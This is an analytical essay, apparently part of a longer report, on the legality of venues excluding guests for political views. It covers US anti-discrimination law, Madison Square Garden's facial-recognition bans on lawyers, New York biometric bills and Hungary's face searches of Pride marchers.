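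An owner could still break federal law if the screening method uses race. Some models estimate a voter's party partly from race. If a venue refused a Black guest because such a model had labelled the guest a Democrat, the guest could argue that race was one of the reasons. The guest would first have to find out how the label was produced, which would be difficult if the venue had bought it from a data broker.

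State laws often prohibit discrimination on more grounds than federal law does, but seldom on the basis of politics. New York's law omits politics, and that omission decided a case about Greg Piatek, a Philadelphia accountant who wore a "Make America Great Again" hat to a Manhattan bar, The Happiest Hour, in January 2017. He said that staff were rude to him and his friends, according to *It's Totally Legal for a Bar to Discriminate Against Trump Supporters* (Bach, 2018). When the group complained, staff allegedly told him that anyone who supported Trump was not welcome and that he had to leave.

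Piatek sued. The bar's lawyers pointed out that neither city nor state law prohibited political discrimination, according to The Washington Times (2018), so Piatek argued instead that the hat expressed a religious belief. His lawyer said he had been paying "spiritual tribute" to the victims of the September 11 attacks. Law & Crime reports that the judge, David Cohen, asked how many people belonged to this spiritual programme and whether it was "a creed of one", and that the lawyer said yes. In April 2018 Cohen ruled for the bar, finding that Piatek had not stated any faith-based principle.

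The religious argument was unlikely to succeed. Many discrimination laws protect "creed", but courts in New York, New Jersey, Minnesota, Washington and Wisconsin have read the word to mean religious belief only. The ruling also shows that a New York bar can openly refuse someone for their politics. Staff did not need a pretext such as a dress code, because the reason Piatek said they gave him was lawful.

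### Places that protect political views

The third premise fails in some cities, counties and territories. Washington, D.C., protects political affiliation but not political views in general. Fort Lauderdale and the Florida county around it have similar rules. The Virgin Islands, Shreveport, Louisiana, and Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, also ban discrimination based on "political affiliation" without defining the term. In disputes over government jobs, courts have often read the same phrase to include support for a cause, so a guest refused for being an activist might have a case in those places.

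Other places go further. Three Maryland counties with over a fifth of the state's people protect opinions about government. In Puerto Rico, refusing a customer over political ideas is a crime, and the customer can also sue. Minnesota forbids businesses to turn people away solely because their clothing displays an organisation's name. Legislators seem to have had motorcycle clubs in mind, and in 2013 a jury awarded $5,600 to a group of motorcyclists whom a café had refused. But the wording would also cover a T-shirt with a political party's name. These details come from Volokh's 2021 survey, so some may have changed.

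Some of the bans on political discrimination are easy to avoid. Officials in Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, decided that a rule against all political activity in a condominium clubhouse was not discrimination, because it treated every party alike. By the same reasoning, an arena there could probably forbid all campaign hats and banners, but it could not admit one party's supporters and refuse the other's.

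Seattle's ban on discrimination by political ideology is among the broadest. It covers conduct connected with a person's beliefs, such as wearing a political hat, unless the conduct causes "substantial and material disruption" of the owner's property rights. Two men who said that businesses had mistreated them over "Make America Great Again" hats lost before the city's civil rights office, which found that the businesses had reacted to belligerence rather than the hats.

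The exception for disruption could remove much of the rule's protection. In 2021 the same office considered an insurance agency that had dismissed an employee after customers learned she belonged to a white nationalist group. It found the dismissal lawful, partly because clients were leaving and strangers were making harassing calls. Volokh objects that a business could use this reasoning against anyone whose beliefs are unpopular enough, by pointing to public hostility. The decision sets no precedent and concerned a job, but an arena in Seattle could try the same defence by saying that other fans had threatened to stay away.

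California's public accommodation law, the Unruh Act, does not mention politics, but the state's highest court has read it as a broad ban on arbitrary discrimination. In a 1970 decision about a shopping centre, *In re Cox*, the court gave examples of customers the owner could not exclude, including people "who wear long hair or unconventional dress", Black people, and members of the far-right John Birch Society or the left-leaning American Civil Liberties Union.

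A 1982 housing case, *Marina Point*, bears more closely on profiling. The court wrote that an owner may not exclude a person who has broken no reasonable rule "solely because he falls within a class of persons" who the owner thinks are more likely to misbehave. It listed political affiliation among its examples. An organiser in California who refused every member of a movement because a few might disrupt the event would be doing what the court described.

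The protection is still uncertain. The remark about political affiliation in *Marina Point* was dictum, meaning the court did not need it to decide the case, so later judges do not have to follow it. In 2013 and 2015, federal judges in California said that the Unruh Act did not cover political affiliation. Neither discussed *Marina Point*, and in the earlier case the plaintiff had conceded the point, so both rulings are weak authority. But four people won a civil rights case in the 1980s after a café ejected them for wearing Nazi pins. A Californian refused by an arena over party membership would have a reasonable claim but no guarantee of winning.

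Even where the law protects a guest's politics, the guest has to prove why staff refused entry. A woman in Madison, Wisconsin, lost her complaint against a tavern because she could not show that it had treated her differently for putting up signs supporting the police. Computerised screening might make proof easier if the guest's lawyers can obtain the records, because a watchlist entry that reads "activist" puts the reason in writing.

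### A ticket to a concert in New York

Section 40-b of New York's Civil Rights Law requires owners to admit anyone over 21 who presents a ticket to a public performance a reasonable time before the start, rather than listing forbidden reasons for refusal. It covers "legitimate theatres, burlesque theatres, music halls, opera houses, concert halls" and circuses, according to the full text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9738* (2026), which would amend it. Khan (2023) reports in *NYC's Madison Square Garden expels so many critics using facial-recognition software* that legislators originally wanted to stop Broadway theatres from barring critics they didn't like.

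Owners may still refuse people whose conduct or speech at the venue is abusive or offensive, or whose actions may lead to a breach of the peace. Both exceptions concern what a guest does on the day. A theatre might try to call a political hat offensive speech, but it would find it much harder to apply either exception to a quiet guest whose posts or party registration it had looked up.

Larry Hutcher and nearly 60 colleagues at his law firm, whom MSG had banned, relied on this section when they sued in 2022. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Working Group on Facial Recognition Technology and Access to Legal Representation* (2023), MSG said it feared that opposing lawyers would talk to its employees at events and collect evidence outside the proper court procedure. In November 2022 the trial judge, Lyle Frank, wrote in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (Supreme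 Court, New York County, 2022) that he could see no rational basis for the policy "except to dissuade attorneys from bringing suit". He ordered MSG to admit the lawyers to concerts and plays if they arrived with valid tickets after the doors had opened.

MSG appealed, and in March 2023 the appeals court agreed that section 40-b required MSG to admit the lawyers to plays and concerts. It also agreed that the section did not cover sport, so Madison Square Garden has to obey it for concerts but not for Knicks games. But the court cancelled Frank's order, holding that the only remedy available was the payment that another section of the law sets for violations. MSG could therefore go on turning the lawyers away from concerts and pay those who sued.

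One of them, Myron Rabij, a lawyer at Hutcher's firm, did win a payment for a time. In April 2023 MSG's cameras identified him at a show in the smaller theatre at Madison Square Garden. The Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act* (2023) reports an allegation that one of the company's lawyers escorted him out. In June Frank awarded Rabij $662.35.

The Appellate Division, First Department, reversed the award in December on procedural grounds, because Frank had ruled before MSG filed its answer to the latest version of the complaint. Some accounts treat the reversal as a victory for the ban, but in the same decision the court refused to dismiss the claims under section 40-b and repeated that the section applied. By then the firm had said it would not continue the case, so no court later decided what MSG owed.

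One guest's award is too small to matter to an arena. Rabij's was about what MSG earns from four average guests. But in the earlier example of a concert crowd of 20,000, the system turned away 5,840 people in an attempt to bar one party's supporters. If all of them were over 21, sued and won the same amount as Rabij, the arena would owe about $3.9 million, roughly four times the revenue it would lose by turning them away. Few people would sue over a few hundred dollars, but a lawyer might find it worthwhile to organise them.

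Section 40-b has a gap that an organiser can use by screening in advance. Frank's order allowed MSG to refuse to sell the lawyers tickets, and to revoke their tickets until they presented them at the door. By the time of the order, the lawyers had stopped contesting most of this. A venue that labelled ticket buyers by their politics weeks ahead and cancelled the unwanted orders would probably avoid the section altogether. The section best protects guests whom the venue recognises only at the entrance, often because somebody else bought the ticket.

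Legislators have tried since January 2023 to add sporting events to the list. They have reintroduced the bill several times, most recently in April 2026, when Senator Brian Kavanagh sponsored a new Senate version that was still in committee in July. LegiScan's *NY A06310* (2025), an entry in a legislative database, listed the Assembly version as dead in September 2026, with no action since January. The bill would give a banned lawyer or critic a right to attend a Knicks game. It would not change the age limit or the rule on revoked tickets, and it doesn't mention facial recognition.

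### Retaliation and the liquor licence

New York officials also looked beyond section 40-b in trying to restrain MSG. In January 2023 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the company that its policy affected about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers, and might violate laws against discrimination and retaliation. CBS News' *New York Attorney General Letitia James says Madison Square Garden lawyer ban* describes the concern that lawyers might decline to represent people with sexual harassment or job discrimination claims against MSG if doing so would get them banned from its venues.

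That argument depends on why the person was excluded. Laws against retaliation protect people who assert a legal right, which helps keep the courts open to others. A guest refused for belonging to a party has usually not asserted any claim against the venue, so the argument would not apply to ordinary political screening. The letter also did not settle the matter for the lawyers, and the Free Speech Project had found no further developments by mid-July 2023.

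The State Liquor Authority's argument would fit political screening better. Its rules let it revoke a licence when premises stop operating as the kind of place it licensed, and it argued that a venue which shuts out a class of people is no longer open to the general public. That argument doesn't depend on who is excluded, and it would be stronger against an arena that refused 30 per cent of its customers than against one that refused some lawyers. Mastro told the court that MSG's policy affected less than 0.8 per cent of New York's lawyers.

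MSG sued to stop the case and lost. *Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp. v New York State Liq. Auth.* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2023) held that the authority could apply its public access standard to arenas and theatres. Judges had accepted the standard for restaurants in 1970. MSG persuaded the court to cancel a subpoena that the authority had sent to an outside party before filing charges. The court did not decide whether the lawyer ban broke the rules, because the authority had not yet held its own hearing.

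The authority dropped the access charges in its July 2026 settlement, so nobody has ruled on that question. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for cleaner government, told Kost that the authority had appeared to be in a strong legal position and "essentially capitulated". The authority is now reviewing whether its rules should cover access to licensed premises. If it adopted a clear rule, a New York arena that screened by party could lose its bar sales all year, which would cost it far more than paying guests who sued.

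### When the Constitution applies

The First Amendment restrains government, so a guest has no free speech claim against a private arena that refuses them on its own initiative. The amendment would apply to a city that ran its own arena and turned away members of one party, because officials may not penalise people for protected speech, even by withholding a benefit they had no duty to provide. The same principle could apply if the police gave a private arena a list of protesters and told it to keep them out.

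Many venues fall between these cases because a public body owns the building and a private organisation hires it. A guest whom the tenant refuses would have to prove state action, meaning that the law should treat the refusal as the government's own. Samantha Sistrunk, a high school student, tried to prove this after a rally for President George H. W. Bush in Strongsville, Ohio, in October 1992.

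The city had let Republican organisers use its common for a dollar. Anyone could collect a free ticket from city hall. Sistrunk arrived wearing a button supporting Bill Clinton, and a Bush campaign official told her she could not wear it inside. She handed it over and went in. She later argued that the city and the campaign had worked so closely that the campaign's conduct counted as the city's. The mayor had helped to organise the rally, the school band had played, and the police had provided security.

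In *Sistrunk v. City of Strongsville* (1996), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Sistrunk because the campaign had free speech rights of its own. The court did not decide how far a public landlord can assist a partisan event before the landlord shares responsibility for who gets in, because the lower court had not developed that question enough.

### Buttons and bumper stickers

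Political organisers have a better claim to choose their audience than commercial arenas do. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade did not have to include a gay, lesbian and bisexual group whose message they did not want to convey, despite a state law on public accommodations. The majority in *Sistrunk* treated a rally like a parade. The campaign wanted television viewers to see an enthusiastic crowd, and Clinton buttons in the audience would have changed that impression. Sistrunk could have worn her button on the pavement outside, or held a rally for Clinton on another day.

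One of the three judges, S. Arthur Spiegel, dissented. He thought the majority had decided a constitutional question unnecessarily and had misapplied *Hurley*. The comparison with a parade has a weak point, because the Boston group wanted to march under its own identity, while most people at a rally only watch and listen.

*Weise v. Casper* tested the argument on two people who had displayed nothing at the event. In March 2005 Leslie Weise and Alex Young went to hear President George W. Bush speak at a museum in Denver. They had tickets and had passed through security. Someone had noticed a sticker on Weise's car that read "No More Blood For Oil", and staff made them leave. *Presidential Event Exclusions* (2010), a blog post about the case, says that the White House office responsible for such events had a policy of excluding all dissenters from the president's public appearances, and that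 the office's manual came to light in a lawsuit.

This was political screening by hand, based on weak evidence. Young had only arrived in the car, and nobody had shown that he agreed with the sticker. A system that labels guests by their companions or their friends' posts would make the same mistake more often.

Weise and Young sued, and in 2010 the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against them by two votes to one. Courthouse News quotes the majority as finding that the right they claimed "was not clearly established" in 2005. Officials are immune from damages in that situation, even if they acted unconstitutionally. The ruling protected the people who had ejected them without deciding whether the ejection was lawful.

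The dissenting judge, William Holloway, would have decided that question for the two guests. Holloway (2010), in *Weise v. Casper*, distinguished Sistrunk's case on two grounds. First, the rally in her case was private, whereas Bush was speaking as president at an event open to the public. Second, she had tried to express an opinion inside, whereas Weise and Young only wanted to listen. Holloway quoted a 2006 ruling from a third appeals court that merely attending a public event does not make someone part of the organiser's message. He also thought it fanciful that any audience could consist only of people who agreed with the president on everything.

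The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2010, which left the lower court's ruling in place but did not endorse it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2010) dissented from that refusal in *Weise v. Casper*, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her. Ginsburg could not see how reasonable officials could have considered the sticker a permissible reason to exclude anyone. Holloway and Ginsburg make the stronger argument where the government is the host. A president's staff were punishing a citizen for criticising his policy, and two silent listeners could hardly have altered his speech.

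Private organisers have more legal freedom to refuse people. American law does not generally require a campaign to invite its opponents to a dinner it hosts. If a city that bans political discrimination tried to make a campaign admit people carrying the other side's signs, *Hurley* would probably protect the campaign. A silent guest whose opinions the organisers had found online is a harder case, because the guest would not change what anyone saw or heard. An organiser could argue that supporters speak less freely when opponents are in the room.

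The DeploraBall was held in Washington, which does have such a ban, but its hosts probably acted within the law. The two people they reportedly refused belonged to an anti-fascist coalition, and the city's ban protects only ties to a political party. The hosts could also have argued that celebrating an election victory is political expression. An arena that bars a critic from a basketball game has no comparable message to protect.

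A campaign that hires a commercial arena could invoke its own speech rights to refuse people. In New York, section 40-b might not help those it turns away. The appeals court held that the section covers Madison Square Garden only while the arena is being used for one of the listed purposes, such as a concert or a play, and a political rally might not qualify.

### Whether automation changes the right

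Of the premises, MSG has defended the fourth most bluntly, remarking that people have always recognised faces and now do so electronically. The argument behind this is serious. If a guard may lawfully refuse someone he knows by sight, it is not obvious why the refusal becomes wrong when a camera recognises the same person. The camera only identifies people. MSG's managers decided to bar the lawyers, and guards carried out the decision.

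Critics answer that the old right to refuse people was tolerable partly because it was hard to use. A guard could remember a few dozen faces, and would never have picked out a lawyer from New Jersey among the parents at a Christmas show. Hoylman-Sigal accused MSG of using the technology to "automate discrimination". At the October 2023 hearing, Justice Jeffrey Oing wondered where such bans would stop. "Today it's attorneys. Tomorrow it's judges," he said, before adding police officers and firefighters. Mastro answered that the policy protected the integrity of litigation, and Justice Ellen Gesmer replied that protecting it was the courts' job.

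Albert Fox Cahn, one of the campaigners in MSG's file, has predicted that people whom a company can ban from a hockey game will one day be banned from grocery stores and pharmacies. For political bans, this is still speculation. Shops in New York do scan faces, but a grocer who refused customers over their opinions would lose sales to the shop next door, just as Piatek could have had his drink at another bar. Cahn's worry is more realistic where one company owns several venues or many businesses share a list, because a person refused at one is then refused at the others too.

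Scanning also affects people with whom the owner has no quarrel, because the cameras have to examine everyone in the queue to find one lawyer. A guard looks at everyone too, but forgets most of them within minutes. MSG said in 2023 that its system kept images only of people it had banned or identified as security risks. If that is accurate, the burden on other guests is small, though they have to trust the company on this. Samuel Levine, New York City's commissioner for consumer protection, considers the risk too great to leave to the companies. He told Lane that such surveillance "opens the door to abuse and discrimination".

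The scale of the technology is a good reason to regulate it, but it cannot be the whole objection to political screening. If it is wrong to refuse a concertgoer for belonging to a political party, it is also wrong when a guard recognises the person from a newspaper photograph. New York's legislators took much the same view in 1941, when they wanted to protect theatre critics from being kept out, even though the critics were few and staff had to recognise them from memory.

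## Laws on face data and political data

A data law can obstruct political screening even if it does not restrict whom a venue may refuse. Staff who may not scan faces will struggle to pick a listed critic out of a queue of strangers, and an organiser has less information about attendees' politics if brokers may not sell party labels. But most such laws cover only one step in the screening process, and an organiser can often refuse the same people by another method.

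### New York's bills against face scanning

New York City's 2021 law on biometric information in businesses has not stopped Madison Square Garden from scanning its guests. The law separately defines several kinds of business, including shops and places of entertainment. New York City Council's *Int. No. 217*, a bill from the council's previous session, would have dropped those definitions and covered every place or provider of public accommodation. Campaigners promote its successor, Int. 213, under the slogan "Ban the Scan".

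The new bill, which Shahana Hanif introduced on 29 January, would ban businesses open to the public from using biometric recognition to verify or identify customers, according to New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026). Lane says this covers scans of the iris, voice, fingerprints and gait as well as the face. Businesses could not sell or share the data, and customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach.

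The council's summary also says that businesses would need a customer's written consent before using the technology, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. If consent works as an exception, a ballpark could keep using facial recognition to admit fans who had enrolled. An arena might then try to add consent to its ticket terms, although a buyer probably couldn't sign for friends who come along. If there is no exception, the bill would end voluntary face ticketing in the city as well as watchlists.

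The right to sue would make a watchlist a greater financial risk, because every customer an arena scanned to find a few personal enemies might have a claim. If an arena scanned 20,000 guests once each in an evening, and a court treated every scan as a reckless breach and awarded the maximum, the arena would owe $100 million, nearly a tenth of MSG Entertainment's annual revenue. Few guests would sue on their own, and a court could award less, but even a small fraction of that sum would exceed the $662.35 that a banned lawyer briefly won under the state's theatre law.

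Support for the bill has grown quickly. REBNY, the city's real estate lobby, listed 12 sponsors in its comments to the council, and by August there were 28, a majority. The council's technology committee held a hearing on 2 March, then laid the bill over, postponing a decision. West Side Spirit's *Council Push to Ban Biometric Data Collection by Stores, Landlords Underway* (2026) linked the hearing to reports of face scanning at Macy's and the grocery chain Wegmans.

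Some of the supporters' arguments have more evidence than others. At the August rally, they pointed to the theft of MSG's data and to Rite Aid, whose system they said had repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. Hanif warned that leaked face data could help federal authorities find and deport immigrants, but she acknowledged this was theoretical.

The bill had still not passed by mid-November. On 13 November 2026, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) praised the council for banning surveillance pricing, in which companies use customers' data to charge them more, and renewed its call for a ban on face recognition in public accommodations. The pricing law lets the city fine companies up to $1,000 per transaction. Its passage suggests that the council is willing to regulate what businesses do with personal data, but face scanning may have more defenders than surveillance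 pricing, since shops say they need it to combat theft.

The state legislature has moved more slowly. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four state bills, which would restrict the police, landlords, public accommodations and schools. The one that matters to arenas, New York Assembly's *A 6211*, would ban biometric surveillance in public accommodations and penalise violations. It would also forbid agreements that authorise a third party to use such a system, so an arena could not hire a vendor to do the scanning. Its sponsor is Tony Simone, the assembly member whose invitation to a Rangers game MSG withdrew after he criticised its cameras. The bill was in committee at its latest recorded action, on 7 January 2026. With the 2025–2026 session almost over, it is unlikely to pass in its present form.

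The campaign says that Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis have passed bans. Its list does not distinguish bans on government use from bans on private use, and only a ban on private use would restrict an arena.

### Names and labels from other sources

Neither Int. 213 nor Simone's bill would prevent an organiser from looking up ticket buyers by name and cancelling the orders of people it dislikes. A ban on scanning might even encourage this, because an owner who could no longer identify opponents at the gate would have more reason to look for them before the event. A companion bill by council member Pierina Sanchez would further limit the sale and sharing of biometric data, but a list of names and supposed party affiliations contains none.

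American limits on identifying and labelling guests are narrow. Clearview's 2022 settlement keeps most private businesses out of its database, but it does not bind PimEyes or any other face search company. The Federal Trade Commission's orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics restrict only those two data brokers, so a venue could buy from another. The commission's order against Rite Aid is a warning to any business that runs a watchlist carelessly, but a venue that tests its system, trains its guards and keeps accurate records could still use the system to exclude its critics.

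California's Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform deals with data brokers as a group, but a business counts as a broker only if it has no direct relationship with the consumer. An arena that sells someone a ticket has such a relationship, so its own file on that customer would probably fall outside the system. Deletion would help more with facts an arena hoped to buy than with notes its staff had written.

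Rules on voter lists may restrain an arena more than a political organiser. Most states prohibit commercial use of the lists, and an arena that used one to screen ticket buyers would struggle to argue that its purpose was not commercial. A campaign checking the guests at its own dinner could argue much more convincingly that its use was political. Political organisers, who have the strongest motive to screen by party, may therefore also have the easiest access to party registrations.

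### Hungary's face searches for Pride marchers

The Hungarian government under Viktor Orbán used the law to make identification easier. Act III of 2025, which parliament passed on 18 March, banned assemblies that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality or transgender identity to children. The Act's declared target was Budapest Pride, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals by Hungarian rights groups for changing the assembly laws. Hungary's supreme court held that any appearance of homosexuality or transgender identity made an assembly unlawful. It upheld a police ban on a Pride march in the city of Pécs that also commemorated Holocaust victims.

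The act made attending a banned march a petty offence and let the police use automated face recognition to identify the marchers. Previously they could use it only for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. From 15 April 2025 they could use it for any petty offence. Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance* put the maximum fine at 550 euros. An appeal did not suspend payment, and after 30 days the tax authority could collect the fine.

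This differs from political screening at a door, since the police would identify people after they had joined the march and punish them instead of turning them away. The Hungarian police also did not need to work out what a marcher thought, which is the hardest step in political screening, because attending the march was itself the offence.

Even so, a face match alone could not prove the offence. The law applied to people who came in response to a call to attend and stayed after the police had expressly told them on the spot that the march was banned. A match could not distinguish them from a resident crossing the road or someone who never heard the announcement.

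Large numbers of people attended despite the threat. Washington Blade (2025) puts the crowd at Budapest Pride in June 2025 at more than 100,000, and the organisers estimated between 350,000 and 400,000. Either figure would make it one of the largest protests of Orbán's years in power. The turnout does not measure how many people stayed away for fear of the cameras. They may have included people with more to lose from exposure, such as teachers or those not publicly out.

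*Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, reports that observers spotted facial recognition vans at both the Budapest and Pécs marches. This is evidence that the police brought the equipment, but not of how many marchers they identified. Prosecutors charged the organiser of Pécs Pride and Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, but the police would not have needed cameras to find either of them.

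ECNL and its partners argue that the law probably violates the EU's AI Act, which they say prohibits real-time biometric surveillance. Their argument depends largely on how soon the authorities identify participants. A joint submission to the United Nations by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other groups warned that this could happen in near-real time, which would support the argument. The argument would be harder to apply to a search that officers ran on recordings a week later, although a marcher might find the resulting fine just as intimidating. ECNL says that the use of face recognition remained unchallenged a year after the law passed.

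Hungary has since partly changed course. On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the child protection provisions behind the assembly ban violated EU law. Péter Magyar, whose party had defeated Orbán's on 12 April, became prime minister in May, and the police allowed that summer's Budapest Pride. However, Czene (2026) reported in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, in the newspaper Népszava, that the ban was still in force on the day of the march. A legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told the paper he suspected the police allowed the march because the government had changed. If he is right, the marchers were relying more on the new government's goodwill than on the law.

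On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on "portrayal" and "promotion" from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The revised law would instead protect children from material that could seriously impair their development. Because the assembly ban refers to the child protection law, the change should leave the ban with little or nothing to prohibit at a Pride march.

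The power to search for faces is in a different act and is probably still in force. Vajdaság MA's *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) reports that the October package amended six laws, and describes new rules on media content, outdoor advertising and babies left in hospitals, but does not mention face recognition. A far-right opposition party asked the president not to sign the package. In June, rights groups had asked parliament to restore the pre-2025 limits on face searches and then hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify them. Unless parliament has restored those limits, the police can still use the technology to identify people for any petty offence, including one committed at an unrelated protest.

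### One concert under different laws

Suppose an arena announces a concert and its owner wants to keep out supporters of a movement that has campaigned against him. Staff copy portraits of 100 activists from public websites to make a watchlist. They also research the ticket buyers and cancel the orders of those who appear to support the movement.

In an American state with no biometric law, the owner could probably do most of this. The limits on Clearview and on voter lists would have little effect, since the staff could use public portraits and posts. An activist identified by the cameras would have to rely on a local ban on political discrimination, if there was one.

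In New York City, the arena can scan the crowd today, as MSG does. An activist over 21 who reached the door with a valid ticket would have a right to enter the concert, but one whose order the arena had already cancelled probably would not. If Int. 213 became law, the cameras would be the riskiest part of the plan, because every guest they scanned could sue. The bill would not make the research on ticket buyers any more unlawful. The owner would most likely respond by switching off the watchlist and cancelling more tickets. Without the watchlist, activists who came on a friend's order could get in.

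In Germany, EU law would apply to both the face data and the political data. The AI Act's ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data would rule out software that judged guests' politics from their faces. This ban may not cover the owner's watchlist, because the camera would only identify the activist, and the evidence of the activist's politics would come from a website. That looks more like identification than biometric categorisation. The ban could be read more broadly, since the guard still finds the political label through the face, but it would then cover almost any search that used a face to find someone's political opinions.

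Even if the arena won that argument, it would still face regulation. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to both biometric data used to identify someone and data about political opinions. The watchlist would involve both, and the research on ticket buyers would involve political opinions even without cameras. Cancelling tickets by name would therefore not avoid the law in Germany as easily as it might in New York.
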